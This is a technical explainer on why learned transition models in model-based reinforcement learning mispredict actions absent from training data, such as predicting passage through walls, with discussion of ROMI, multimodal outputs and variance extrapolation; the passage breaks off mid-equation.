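# How Learned Transition Models Fail on Actions Outside Their Training Data

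## Transition models and actions outside the training data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a transition model of its environment, which predicts where each action would lead. The agent can then test actions in the model, which reduces the number of real-world trials and the risk of damaging a robot. The predictions are least reliable for actions that the training data never showed in the situation at hand, and the errors can be crude, such as predicting that the agent will walk straight through a wall.

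The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a reward R(s,a), and a transition distribution p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

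A transition model, or dynamics model, is a learned approximation of p(s′|s,a). The term "world model" is looser. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that some researchers use it for a learned transition function with a reward predictor, and others for general-purpose simulators of many kinds. Most often it refers to a transition model that predicts images or latent states, which are learned numerical codes of images.

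A one-dimensional example shows most of the difficulty. An agent stands at position x in a long corridor, with a solid wall across it at x = 5. Its action a is a step between −1 and 1. In open space the agent moves to x′ = x + a. The wall stops any step that would cross it, so for an agent on the left the true dynamics are x′ = min(x + a, 5). A full step right from 4.5 ends at 5, not 5.5. On the right side, the wall blocks steps to the left in the same way, but an agent that starts on the left never gets there.

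### Training and use

The training data are recorded transitions (s, a, s′). The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a person, a script or an earlier agent. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has a fixed set of transitions and no further access to the environment (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Their *D4RL* is a widely used collection of datasets for this setting.

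The simplest way to fit a model is by squared error. A network f with weights θ takes in s and a and outputs a predicted next state, and training adjusts θ to minimise

(1/N) Σ ‖s′ − f_θ(s,a)‖²

over the N recorded transitions. A probabilistic model outputs a distribution instead, commonly a Gaussian with mean μ(s,a) and standard deviation σ(s,a). Training then maximises the log-likelihood Σ log p_θ(s′|s,a), a measure of how much probability the model gave to what actually happened. With a constant σ the two objectives lead to the same mean. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that many systems predict the change in state rather than the next state, because long predictions are then more stable. In the corridor, such a network has to output a change of a almost everywhere and a smaller one just before the wall.

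*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for this research, distinguishes two ways of using a model to choose actions. One is model predictive control, in which the agent searches at decision time. It simulates many action sequences in the model, carries out the beginning of the best one, observes the result and searches again. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples sequences from a Gaussian, keeps the best-scoring ones, refits the Gaussian to them and repeats. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a released configuration that simulates 9,000 sequences for each plan, in 30 rounds of 300, with each sequence covering 30 steps of the environment.

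The other way is to train a policy on rollouts, which are sequences of states made by feeding the model's predictions back into it. In both uses, the model may have to predict the results of actions that the behaviour policy never chose.

### Support, and three ways to leave it

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) define the support of a dataset as the set of state-action pairs that occur in it. When positions are continuous, hardly any exact pair occurs twice, so this definition, taken literally, excludes almost everything. In practice, support depends on distance to the recorded pairs, with good coverage where many lie close together and poor coverage where the nearest one is far away. An action is out-of-distribution if the data do not cover it in the state where the model is queried, even if it occurs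 often in other states.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the corridor turned round early, so that every recorded step ended short of the wall. Actions can fall outside these data in three ways. An action's value may be new everywhere, such as a step of 3 made possible by a stronger motor. A familiar action may be new in a particular state. For example, the data contain thousands of full steps right around x = 2 but none around x = 4.5, although the agent often visited 4.5 and stepped back. Finally, every state-action pair may be familiar and only the order of the actions new.

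Putting recorded actions in a new order should not harm a Markov model's predictions, because the model needs only the current state and action. Researchers rely on this when an agent combines recorded trips from A to B and from B to C to travel from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call "stitching". A new order can cause problems when a model takes several actions as one input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained models that predict the final outcome of a whole action sequence, so a sequence in an unrecorded order is an input missing from the training data. The same happens on a smaller scale in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), where the world model receives five successive two-dimensional actions as one ten-dimensional action.

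The effect of the order of moves alone is hard to measure. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a two-room test on data in which no trajectory passed through the door. Their planner reached the goal in 34.4% of attempts, compared with 79.6% when trained on the same amount of good-quality data. But leaving out those trajectories may also have removed individual moves in the doorway, so the lower success rate may be due partly to untried state-action pairs and not only to the new order.

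Near walls, the main concern is a familiar action taken in an untried state. In open space, a model can safely assume that a step has the same effect from one position as from another, and it can probably extrapolate to a somewhat longer step. The same step has a different effect at a wall, and behaviour policies tend to keep away from walls. The data for Maze2D, a maze test in D4RL, come from a controller that follows planned waypoints, and *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) describes the resulting paths as collision-free. Maes and colleagues similarly note that contact in general occurs only under certain behaviours, which a dataset may lack.

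### Why the data leave the answer open

Both training objectives are sums over recorded transitions. The pair x = 4.5, a = 1 contributes no term to either sum, so the model's prediction for it does not affect the loss. Ni and colleagues state formally that the maximum-likelihood model is undefined outside the support of the data, and that the data determine only a set of models that agree on the recorded pairs. In the corridor, that set includes x + a, which lets the agent pass through the wall; min(x + a, 5), which is correct; and a function that equals x + a up to 5 and −40 beyond it. All three have zero training error. Held-out test data would not distinguish them either if the same careful behaviour policy collected it.

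A neural network still outputs a number for the untried pair, in the same format as for a pair that appears many times in the training data. Because the data contain no outcome for the untried pair, the number depends on the architecture, the initial weights, whether the network predicts positions or changes in position, and how long training ran. The same weights produce the predictions at x = 2 and x = 4.5, so the output near the wall is largely a by-product of fitting the open corridor.

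The gap was easier to see in older methods. If the corridor is divided into cells and the agent moves one cell at a time, the model can be a table that counts where each action led from each cell. An untried action has no counts, so calculating its transition probabilities means dividing zero by zero, and someone has to choose a rule for that case. Dyna-Q, an algorithm that combines real experience with planning in such a table, avoids the problem because its planner samples only cell-action pairs that the agent has already tried.

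Dyna-Q+, a variant of Dyna-Q, includes untried actions in planning and initially assumes that they return the agent to the same state with zero reward. This assumption is correct about where a step into a wall leads, but wrong about a step into open space until the agent tries it. Dyna-Q+ also adds a bonus of κ√τ to simulated rewards so that the agent goes back to neglected actions, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the state-action pair and κ is a small constant.

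*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) treats unknown state-action pairs optimistically. Its model assumes that each one gives the maximum reward and leads with probability 1 to a fictitious extra state, where every action again gives the maximum reward. A pair stays unknown until the agent has recorded enough outcomes from it, and the required number rises with the number of states, the planning horizon and the accuracy demanded. An R-max agent in the corridor would therefore walk up to the wall and push against it until it had recorded enough outcomes.

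Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this procedure reaches near-optimal reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof depends on the agent being able to try unfamiliar actions and observe the results. With a fixed dataset, the same rule would draw a planner towards every untried action, and no new data would correct it. Some offline methods therefore treat unknown state-action pairs as leading to a bad terminal state instead. A neural network's output for an untried pair is also a default, although no designer chose it.

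### One step and many

One-step error is the distance between the predicted and the real next state when the model starts from a real state. In a rollout each prediction becomes the next input, so errors can compound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard estimate of how fast. Assume that the one-step error never exceeds ε, and that the dynamics stretch the gap between any two states by at most a factor L per step (the Lipschitz constant). Each step then multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε, which after H steps comes to

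ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.5 and H = 10, the bound is about 113ε. In the open corridor, L = 1 and the errors add up to at most Hε.

Both assumptions fail at the wall. ε has to bound the error on the pairs that the rollout visits, and a low training error doesn't guarantee such a bound outside the support. There is also no finite L across a thin wall. Two agents at 4.99 and 5.01 start only 0.02 apart, but after a full step right one is at 5 and the other at 6.01.

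A model that has learned x′ = x + a and simulates three full steps right from 4.5 predicts 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The real agent stays at 5, so the errors are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Only the first prediction is wrong as a one-step prediction, because the other two would be correct for an agent that really stood on the far side. A shorter rollout would limit the later errors but would not correct the first. Ni and colleagues routinely train policies on rollouts of 64 to 512 steps because, in their method, short rollouts made the policy's estimates of future reward far too high.

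### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. On a slippery floor, the same step from the same spot can end in different places, and more data would only improve the estimate of the spread. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more data would reduce it. The corridor has no randomness, so any uncertainty about the step from 4.5 is epistemic, and a few recorded bumps into the wall would remove most of it. The σ of a Gaussian model is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty. However, Lutter and colleagues remark that most experiments with such models use deterministic environments, where σ serves other purposes, such as letting a small network be less precise in difficult states.

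To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train an ensemble of several networks on the same data, with different initial weights and different batches, and measure how much their predictions differ. Ni and colleagues use the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. They tried this on a toy problem with two slot-machine arms and data from only one of them, and the networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the untried arm as about the other. In the corridor, though, five networks that have all learned x + a would all predict 5.5.

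### The standard mazes

Much of the evidence about walls comes from a few simulated mazes. In Maze2D, the agent is a point that accelerates in two dimensions and must reach a fixed goal. AntMaze keeps the layouts but replaces the point with a four-legged robot with eight joints. PointMaze is a similar maze in which the actions are forces, so velocity and inertia matter, as *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) explains. Wall, in the same paper, has two rooms joined by one narrow door, and its actions are plain displacements. TwoRoom is almost the same test. In the version by Sobal and colleagues, the model receives images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a move that would cross the wall leaves the agent where its path meets the wall, as in the corridor.

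Datasets from similarly named mazes can cover different actions. According to *Diffusion Forcing*, the Maze2D recordings avoid the walls, but the PointMaze recordings in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* come from randomly sampled actions, which probably include many pushes against them. A model trained on the random data may therefore correctly predict that walls block movement because it had examples of collisions, whereas a model trained on the recordings that avoid walls would have had to learn this without them.

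Most papers also report only how often the agent reaches its goal, which measures the transition model indirectly. Zhang and Li tested a released world model, JEPA-WM, on Wall. With the same network making the predictions, the agent succeeded in 73.6% of episodes when the planner followed a single plan to the end, and in 87.5% when the planner replanned from a new observation after each action. If a replanning agent plans a route through the wall, it gets a new image of itself in front of the wall and another chance to find the door, so its success rate can be high even when the model makes quite a few impossible predictions.

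## Why the model predicts passage through a wall

Suppose that the furthest step in the careful corridor dataset landed at 4.8, so x + a is never more than 4.8 in any row. Of the rules that fit such data perfectly, two matter here:

A: x′ = x + a

B: x′ = min(x + a, 5)

The minimum in rule B changes the result only when x + a exceeds 5, which never happens in the data. For x = 4.5 and a = 1, rule A gives 5.5, half a unit past the wall, and rule B gives the correct answer, 5.0.

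Rule B belongs to the family x′ = min(x + a, c), where c is the wall's position. Any c of 4.8 or more fits the data perfectly. So even someone who already knew that a wall stops movement could learn from these rows only that there is no wall before 4.8.

Longer tests on held-out data don't help either. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) validates its model by feeding it sequences of H recorded actions and comparing the predicted states with the recorded ones. Rule A would pass this test for any H, since the recorded sequences never reach the wall.

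The rest of the system may not catch the error. A conventional motion planner checks each candidate movement against known obstacles. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a planner that instead relies on a learned latent transition function to predict no motion into obstacles. It has no separate collision check and relies on replanning when the model gets this wrong. With rule A, such a planner would accept 5.5 as a reachable position.

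### What a few collisions would change

One recorded collision, such as x = 4.5, a = 1, x′ = 5.0, is enough to tell the rules apart. With this row added, rule B still fits the data exactly, but rule A has a squared error of 0.25 on the new row. If the model has the form min(x + a, c), the row fixes c at 5, and the model is then right everywhere to the left of the wall.

An ordinary neural network doesn't have this form built in, and a single row has little influence on what it learns. In a dataset of 10,000 rows, a squared error of 0.25 on one row raises the mean squared error by only 0.000025. If the recorded next positions contained measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise would contribute about 0.0025, a hundred times as much, and training could easily stop before the network fit the collision. A network that did fit the row might change its predictions only close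 to that row, and still predict that a step from 4.9 passes through the wall.

Collisions at many positions and step sizes would do more to move the network away from rule A. For positions from 0 to 5 and steps from −1 to 1, the position-step pairs that lead to a collision form a triangle with corners at (4, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 1), which is 5% of all pairs. If the behaviour policy sampled pairs uniformly, rule A would have a mean squared error of 1/120, or about 0.008. That error is large enough for training to correct, at least on clean data.

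### Why training tends to find the wrong rule

Without collisions, the network's design and the training procedure both tend to favour rule A.

One reason is that transition models are often trained to predict the change in state. In the careful data the change equals a in every row, so a network can reach zero loss without using x. The correct change is min(a, 5 − x), which depends on position only inside the collision triangle, so a network that always predicts a is wrong only there.

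The model also predicts passage because of how networks extrapolate. The pair (4.5, 1) has x + a = 5.5, but any weighted average of recorded pairs has x + a of at most 4.8. The pair therefore lies outside the data, and the model has to extrapolate to it however many pairs are recorded.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictions of a network using ReLU, a common activation function that outputs max(0, z), approach a constant slope along any straight line outwards from the origin. The slope is within ε of its limit at a distance of order 1/ε. The proof assumes a two-layer network of infinite width, trained in infinitesimal steps, but in experiments with ordinary networks the predictions became linear almost as soon as they left the training range, and straight lines fitted them with an R² above 0.99. In the corridor, the correct slope falls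 from 1 to 0 at x + a = 5, just past the last recorded landing at 4.8. A network that continues at slope 1 beyond that point predicts passage through the wall.

A second theorem in the same paper applies even more directly to the corridor. If the true function is linear and the training inputs surround the origin in every direction, the idealised network converges to that function everywhere as the amount of data grows. Xu and colleagues offer this as a condition for extrapolating well. But the careful rows are identical to those from a corridor with no wall, where the true function is x + a. Once the inputs and outputs are centred on their averages, as is usual, the rows also surround the origin. The idealised network therefore converges to that function, and more data from the open floor only brings its prediction for (4.5, 1) closer to 5.5.

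The same tendency should help once the training data includes some collisions. If the network has learned from gentle bumps that the slope just past contact is zero, extending that slope in a straight line will probably give the right answer for harder pushes too.

Not all networks extrapolate linearly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images, on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best prediction a network could make if its output could not depend on the input. They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output.

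For a corridor model trained on images with squared error, that constant would be the average of the training targets. If the model predicts changes and the agent walked back and forth equally often, the average change is about zero, so the agent would appear to stay at 4.5. If the model predicts positions, the agent would jump to somewhere near the middle of its recorded range. In neither case would the agent pass through the wall. However, Kang and colleagues used inputs that look unfamiliar, such as rotated, noisy or redrawn pictures. In the corridor, an agent at 4.5 and a full step right are each familiar and only their combination is new, so the drift toward the constant is probably weak.

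A transition model written as a program starts from different assumptions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reproduces an output from a method by Curtis and colleagues, in which a language model revises the transition function of a grid world. The existing program treated lava as impassable. Recorded moves showed the agent walking into lava cells, so the language model removed the lava check and kept the one for walls. It could correct the overly cautious assumption about lava only because the agent had stepped into some. The program would still treat a wall as solid even if the agent had never touched it.

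A model written out explicitly may still predict contact poorly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent built a controller for Maze2D from readable environment rules and a non-neural motion model fitted to the offline data. The agent compared nine candidate controllers from 2,970 recorded starting points, and repeated the comparison with the assumed action strength 10% higher and 10% lower. According to the paper, these checks did not establish reliable control near contacts, partly because the fitting and the checks used data from the same source.

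### The sharp break at contact

Contact is hard to learn even when the data include it. In the corridor, the predicted position is continuous, and only its slope changes abruptly at the wall. The change is more severe for an agent with momentum, because its velocity drops to zero almost instantly.

In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) argue that common training methods tend to choose the smoothest function that fits the data, which conflicts with this kind of break. In their simplest experiment, a mass falls towards springy ground from a height of 1, and a network predicts the mass's velocity one second later from its initial velocity. They trained 100 networks on soft ground and 100 on ground 25 times as stiff, each with 20 noisy training points. On the stiff ground, the error against the true dynamics was 413% higher and the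 variance between the networks was 309% higher.

They then simulated a cube thrown onto the ground at three levels of stiffness. Networks trained on 5,000 throws onto the stiffest ground had a higher training error than networks trained on 100 throws onto either of the softer grounds. Going from 50 throws to 5,000 cut the gap between training and test error by a factor of more than 100 on the softer grounds, but by less than 10 on the stiffest. Some of the difficulty comes from noise, because a tiny error in the starting position can change how a hard cube bounces. Parmar and colleagues ran the exact simulator from the same noisy starting points and found that noise accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on the stiffest ground.

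In this study, networks that predicted the next velocity did better than networks that predicted the change in velocity, at all three stiffness levels. This makes sense for impacts, where the velocity afterwards is often near zero while the change depends on how fast the object arrived. The simulator, MuJoCo, also allowed some penetration. The 100 mm wide cube sank as much as 12 mm into the stiffest ground, a setting comparable to MuJoCo's default. PointMaze also runs on MuJoCo, so a very small predicted penetration of a wall there could match what the simulator does.

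A smooth fit can predict too little movement as well as too much. A network trained on only a few collisions may spread their effect over nearby state-action pairs, slowing steps that should be free while letting harder pushes go too far. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched for ordinary starting conditions that make world models fail, and found a case opposite to a wall crossing, in which the model misses an opening in a wall. Of 900 valid configurations of the Wall test, 92 (about 10%) were cases with no crossing. The search had prioritised this set, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often the error happens in normal use.

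Other work suggests that the sharpness of contact is more a practical difficulty than a limit of neural networks. In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) tested the claim that networks need special modules for collisions. Their general-purpose simulators, which represent objects as graphs, used only 8 to 16 recorded throws of a real cube to predict its path more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators did. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer and colleagues (2020) used 60 seconds of real-world data to train a model that learned realistic impacts and that objects don't pass through each other. Their method relied on strong assumptions, such as that objects are rigid and that their motion without contact is known exactly.

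These results weaken the argument that deep networks can't represent a wall, but they don't solve the problem in the corridor. A cube thrown at the ground hits it every time, so the training data were full of collisions despite being short. In the corridor, a careful behaviour policy can run for hours without a collision.

### Repeated jumps in Counter-Strike

A similar error appeared in a much larger model. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) present DIAMOND in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. It is a world model that generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained a version with 381 million parameters on 87 hours of people playing the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* on a single map. People can play inside the model with a keyboard and mouse.

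Pressing jump in mid-air does nothing in the real game, but in the model it makes the player jump again. Alonso and colleagues explain that successive jumps were too rare in the recorded play for the model to learn to ignore the second one. It generalised a jump's effect on the scene from the ground to mid-air.

Pressing jump in mid-air is similar to the wall case. The jump key is a familiar action, and being in mid-air is a familiar state because every ordinary jump leads to it. The training data seldom contains the two together, so the model applies the rule that holds in the common case. However, the recordings probably contain a few mid-air presses, which makes this case closer to the one with a single collision among 10,000 rows than to the corridor with no collisions.

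Alonso and colleagues observed the error while playing in the model and give no count of how often it occurs. They expect a larger model and more data to fix many such problems. More data should help with the jumps if it includes more mid-air key presses, but another thousand hours with hardly any such presses would add little. The researchers also report that walking up to a wall can make the model produce a new weapon or a different part of the map. They attribute this to the model's short memory, so it is a separate fault from generalising an action too far.

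### ROMI: running the model backwards

The wall problem motivated a method called Reverse Offline Model-based Imagination (ROMI). *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a U-shaped maze and a dataset whose trajectories never hit a wall. An agent trained on these data has no information about the walls. A normal, forward-predicting transition model may generate a rollout that goes straight through a wall to the goal, and the agent then learns to walk into the wall.

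ROMI instead learns a reverse model, which predicts the previous state s and the reward from the next state s′ and the action a. The algorithm picks a recorded state, samples an action that could have led there, predicts the state the agent came from, and repeats, going back five steps in the mazes. The actions come from a generative network trained on the dataset or, in Maze2D, from a uniform random choice. ROMI adds the predicted transitions to the real ones and trains a policy on the mixture with an existing model-free algorithm, such as BCQ.

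The argument for generating rollouts backwards is that they always end in a recorded state. A forward rollout starts in a recorded state but can end in one the data never covered. If the policy's estimate of future reward there is too high, the policy learns to go there. A reverse rollout may start in an impossible state, but it then teaches the policy only how to get from there back to a recorded state. This does no harm, because the real agent is never in the impossible state.

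To test whether the direction mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the same method with a forward model. The scores below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations, on the D4RL scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. In the sparse tasks the agent gets reward only at the goal, and in the dense tasks the reward also guides it there.

| Maze2D task | Reverse model | Forward model | BCQ without a model |
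|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, U-maze | 139.5 ± 3.6 | 8.1 ± 15.5 | 41.1 ± 7.6 |
| Sparse, medium | 82.4 ± 15.2 | 93.6 ± 41.3 | 9.7 ± 14.2 |
| Sparse, large | 83.1 ± 22.1 | −2.5 ± 0.0 | 38.3 ± 10.4 |
| Dense, U-maze | 98.3 ± 2.5 | 30.7 ± 0.9 | 37.0 ± 5.3 |
| Dense, medium | 102.6 ± 32.4 | 64.7 ± 37.0 | 37.9 ± 4.5 |
| Dense, large | 124.0 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 7.1 | 79.8 ± 12.2 |

Adding forward rollouts gave worse results than using no model in the U-maze and the large maze, but the forward model scored higher in the sparse medium maze. Wang and colleagues note that this maze has fewer obstacles on the diagonal to the goal, so a straight path does less harm. The result fits their account, but with three runs and a standard deviation of 41.3, the difference may also be due to chance. In AntMaze, the forward version did better in both small U-shaped mazes, and the reverse version did better in all four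 larger ones.

The reverse model was no more accurate than the forward model. Its one-step mean squared error on held-out data from the sparse U-maze was 0.0061, compared with 0.0062 for the forward model, and it was slightly worse in the sparse large maze. The held-out transitions come from the same dataset, so these errors can't show what either model predicts at a wall.

The argument for ROMI breaks down when the wall is thin and the data cover both sides. Suppose the dataset contains the position 5.5, on the far side of the corridor's wall. A reverse model that has learned x = x′ − a traces a step of 1 back from 5.5 to 4.5. A forward model would make the same false transition, and here both endpoints are in the data. In a maze with walls thicker than five simulated steps, the reverse rollout would stop inside the wall and cause no trouble. Some of ROMI's success in Maze2D may therefore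 depend on thick walls and short rollouts.

The scores also depend on whether an agent stays at the goal, where it earns its reward. The recorded agents in Maze2D were always moving, so the data contain no examples of this. When Wang and colleagues plotted the paths in the sparse U-maze, the BCQ agent reached the goal and then drifted in and out of it, whereas the ROMI agent stayed close. They also measured how far each agent strayed from the nearest recorded state. ROMI and BCQ stayed close to the data, while the forward methods strayed further and touched walls. These returns and paths are good evidence that the direction of the rollouts changed the agents' behaviour as expected, but Wang and colleagues did not query the forward model beside a wall and count how often it predicted a position on the other side.

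### Measuring the step itself

Returns are a poor substitute for that count. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a world model for TwoRoom that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three saved versions of the model, those with better one-step accuracy reached more of the near goals, but the least accurate version reached the largest share of the far goals.

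An agent can also get stuck at a wall for reasons other than its transition model, such as wrong position labels or a bad measure of progress. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* tested a planner in DotWall, another layout with two rooms and a door. When the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, the planner succeeded in 4 of 23 cases. With a new cost function but the same world model and search settings, it succeeded in 22. The old cost function had not consistently rewarded the detour through the door.

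Measuring impossible steps directly requires a definition of them. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) separate predicted states that no action could produce from states that are reachable, but not with the action taken. From 4.5 in the corridor, an agent can reach anything from 3.5 to 5. A prediction of 5.5 is therefore unreachable, while a prediction of 4.7 after a full step right is reachable but wrong for that action. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the single-step errors of a released world model, DINO-WM, on Wall and PointMaze. The error was uneven across the image, with about a third of it in the most suspicious fifth of the patches. They did not count wall crossings separately from other errors.

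*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) checks every predicted transition in a version of Pac-Man against the game's rules, regardless of earlier mistakes in the rollout. Validity stayed high for all the models on the deterministic rules, including those for Pac-Man's own movement, the board and collisions. Most of the persistent errors involved the ghosts, which move randomly. Pac-Man players often run into walls, so the training data probably include many blocked moves. If so, the result shows that models can learn that walls block movement from examples of contact, unlike in a corridor where careful movement leaves few or no such examples in the data.

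*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) provides another suitable format. Each of its 19,993 examples contains a maze map and one action, and the task is to predict the agent's next position. But the examples come from random movement, which would again include collisions.

Unlike these tests, *Plan To Predict* (2023) controlled what the training data left out. It lengthened a wall in the medium Maze2D layout and discarded some of the data from one region. Rollouts from MOPO, a well-known offline method, moved into the region with little data, while those from the paper's own method mostly stayed out of it. However, the experiment measured prediction error accumulated along whole rollouts, and it removed data by region rather than by whether the agent touched a wall.

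A cleaner test would be to train the same network twice, once on all the data and once with every collision removed, and then have both versions predict the result of steps into the wall. The corridor derivation implies that the second version will predict that the agent passes through the wall, moving about as far as it would in an unobstructed step.

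## Collapsed, inflated and averaged next-state distributions

Rule A gives a single wrong position. Many transition models instead output a distribution over next states, whose spread and shape can also be wrong. For an unseen action, the distribution may be far too narrow or far too wide. A model can also predict a state halfway between two possible outcomes, even when the training data cover the action well.

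### Averages of incompatible outcomes

Suppose the corridor's wall is thick and fills the space between 4 and 6. It has a door that is open half the time at random, and the agent can't see whether it is open. An agent at 4 that tries to go through ends its move at 6 if the door is open and stays at 4 if it is shut. If both outcomes occur equally often in the data, a model that predicts a single position m has an expected squared error of

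½(4 − m)² + ½(6 − m)² = 1 + (m − 5)²

The best prediction is therefore 5, in the middle of the wall, where the agent never ends up.

A Gaussian output doesn't solve this. The best fit has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, which correctly captures the spread of the two outcomes, but the most likely position is still the middle of the wall, and about 68% of samples land inside the wall. *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) makes the same point about squared error and single Gaussians in general. Its example is an earlier network that predicts the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which ghosts turn at random at junctions. The network averages the possible turns, so the ghosts blur and disappear within a few frames.

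More data would not correct this error, since a million more attempts at the door would only bring the prediction closer to 5. The error in the corridor without recorded collisions is different because the model's output format can represent the right answer there, and the model would learn it from a varied set of collisions.

### Outputs that keep outcomes apart

A mixture model outputs several Gaussians with a weight for each. Two narrow ones at 4 and 6, each with weight ½, describe the door correctly. Moerland and colleagues doubt that mixtures scale to complex states such as images. A Gaussian that includes the correlations between all pixels needs too many parameters. If each pixel has its own mixture, the correlations are lost, and a sampled image might show the agent on both sides of the wall or on neither.

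Moerland and colleagues prefer latent-variable models, in which the network receives a random code z along with the state and action, and different values of z can produce different outcomes. During training, a second network infers z from the real next state. When making predictions, the model draws z from a learned prior distribution. They tested this on a toy function that has one possible outcome for some inputs and two or three for others. The latent-variable models kept the outcomes separate and still predicted a single outcome where only one was possible. The version with a discrete z fitted best.

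Training can also produce a network that ignores z. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 30%. Given that outcome, a good inference network would assign nearly all probability to the matching z, but the training objective penalises this departure from the 30% prior by about 1.2 units of log-likelihood. Early in training, z does little to improve the rest of the network's predictions, so the penalty dominates and training may settle on a z that carries no information. The model then predicts the average outcome again. Moerland and colleagues address this by applying a fixed minimum penalty however little z encodes, so reducing the information in z below that level does not lower the loss.

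Diffusion models such as DIAMOND can also represent separate outcomes, but they occasionally produce samples between them. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million samples from the model, some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. The cause is similar to the difficulty with contact. Denoising moves each sample towards a cluster, and the direction should flip abruptly between two clusters, but the network learns a gradual change. The in-between samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or clusters further apart.

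For the door, a diffusion model would therefore place most samples near 4 or 6 and a few inside the wall, which is much better than predicting 5 every time. However, Aithal and colleagues studied models without actions, so their rates don't apply directly here. Interpolation is also sometimes correct, as *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out. A model that has seen steps of 0.4 and 0.6 should be able to predict a step of 0.5.

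None of these outputs can supply an outcome that the training data lack. With no collisions in the corridor data, every mixture component and every value of z would fit x + a, and a diffusion model's samples for a full step from 4.5 would probably cluster around 5.5. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found a similar dependence on data in a 350-million-parameter world model that uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They trained it on about 20 million video frames from 200 simulated tasks, and its errors concentrated in regions with little data, especially at the edges of what the recorded agents had visited.

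Some of these errors arise before the transition model runs. Given an unfamiliar maze, the image encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. Even a perfect transition model would then predict collisions with the wrong walls.

### Variance outside the data

For a Gaussian over one number, maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising

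Σ [ (s′ − μ)² / σ² + ln σ² ]

over the recorded transitions, where μ and σ both depend on the state and action. The first term is large if σ is too small for the model's errors, and the second is large if σ is too big. For an error of size e, the two balance at σ = e.

For an untried action, neither term exists, so nothing determines σ. While developing PETS, an algorithm that plans with an ensemble of Gaussian models, Chua, Calandra and colleagues found that the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity in states the model had not seen before (*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, 2018).

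Networks commonly output the logarithm of the variance, because exponentiating it always gives a positive number, but this magnifies the problem. Suppose the log-variance is −6 at the edge of the data, which is a standard deviation of 0.05, and changes by 2 per unit of action. If the network extrapolates in a straight line, then four units further on the log-variance is either 2 or −14, and the standard deviation is about 2.7 or 0.0009. The result depends on the slope that the network happened to learn inside the data. It might have learned a rising slope, for instance, because its errors were slightly larger for longer steps.

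In a deterministic environment, training also reduces the predicted variance in the region the data covers. Once the mean is exact, the first term is zero, and the second falls without limit as σ shrinks. A corridor model that has learned x + a could easily predict σ = 0.05 for a full step from 4.5. The true result, 5, would then be ten standard deviations from the predicted mean of 5.5.

Chua and colleagues dealt with the extremes by bounding the log-variance ℓ in two steps:

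ℓ₁ = ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ)

ℓ₂ = ℓ_min + softplus(ℓ₁ − ℓ_min)

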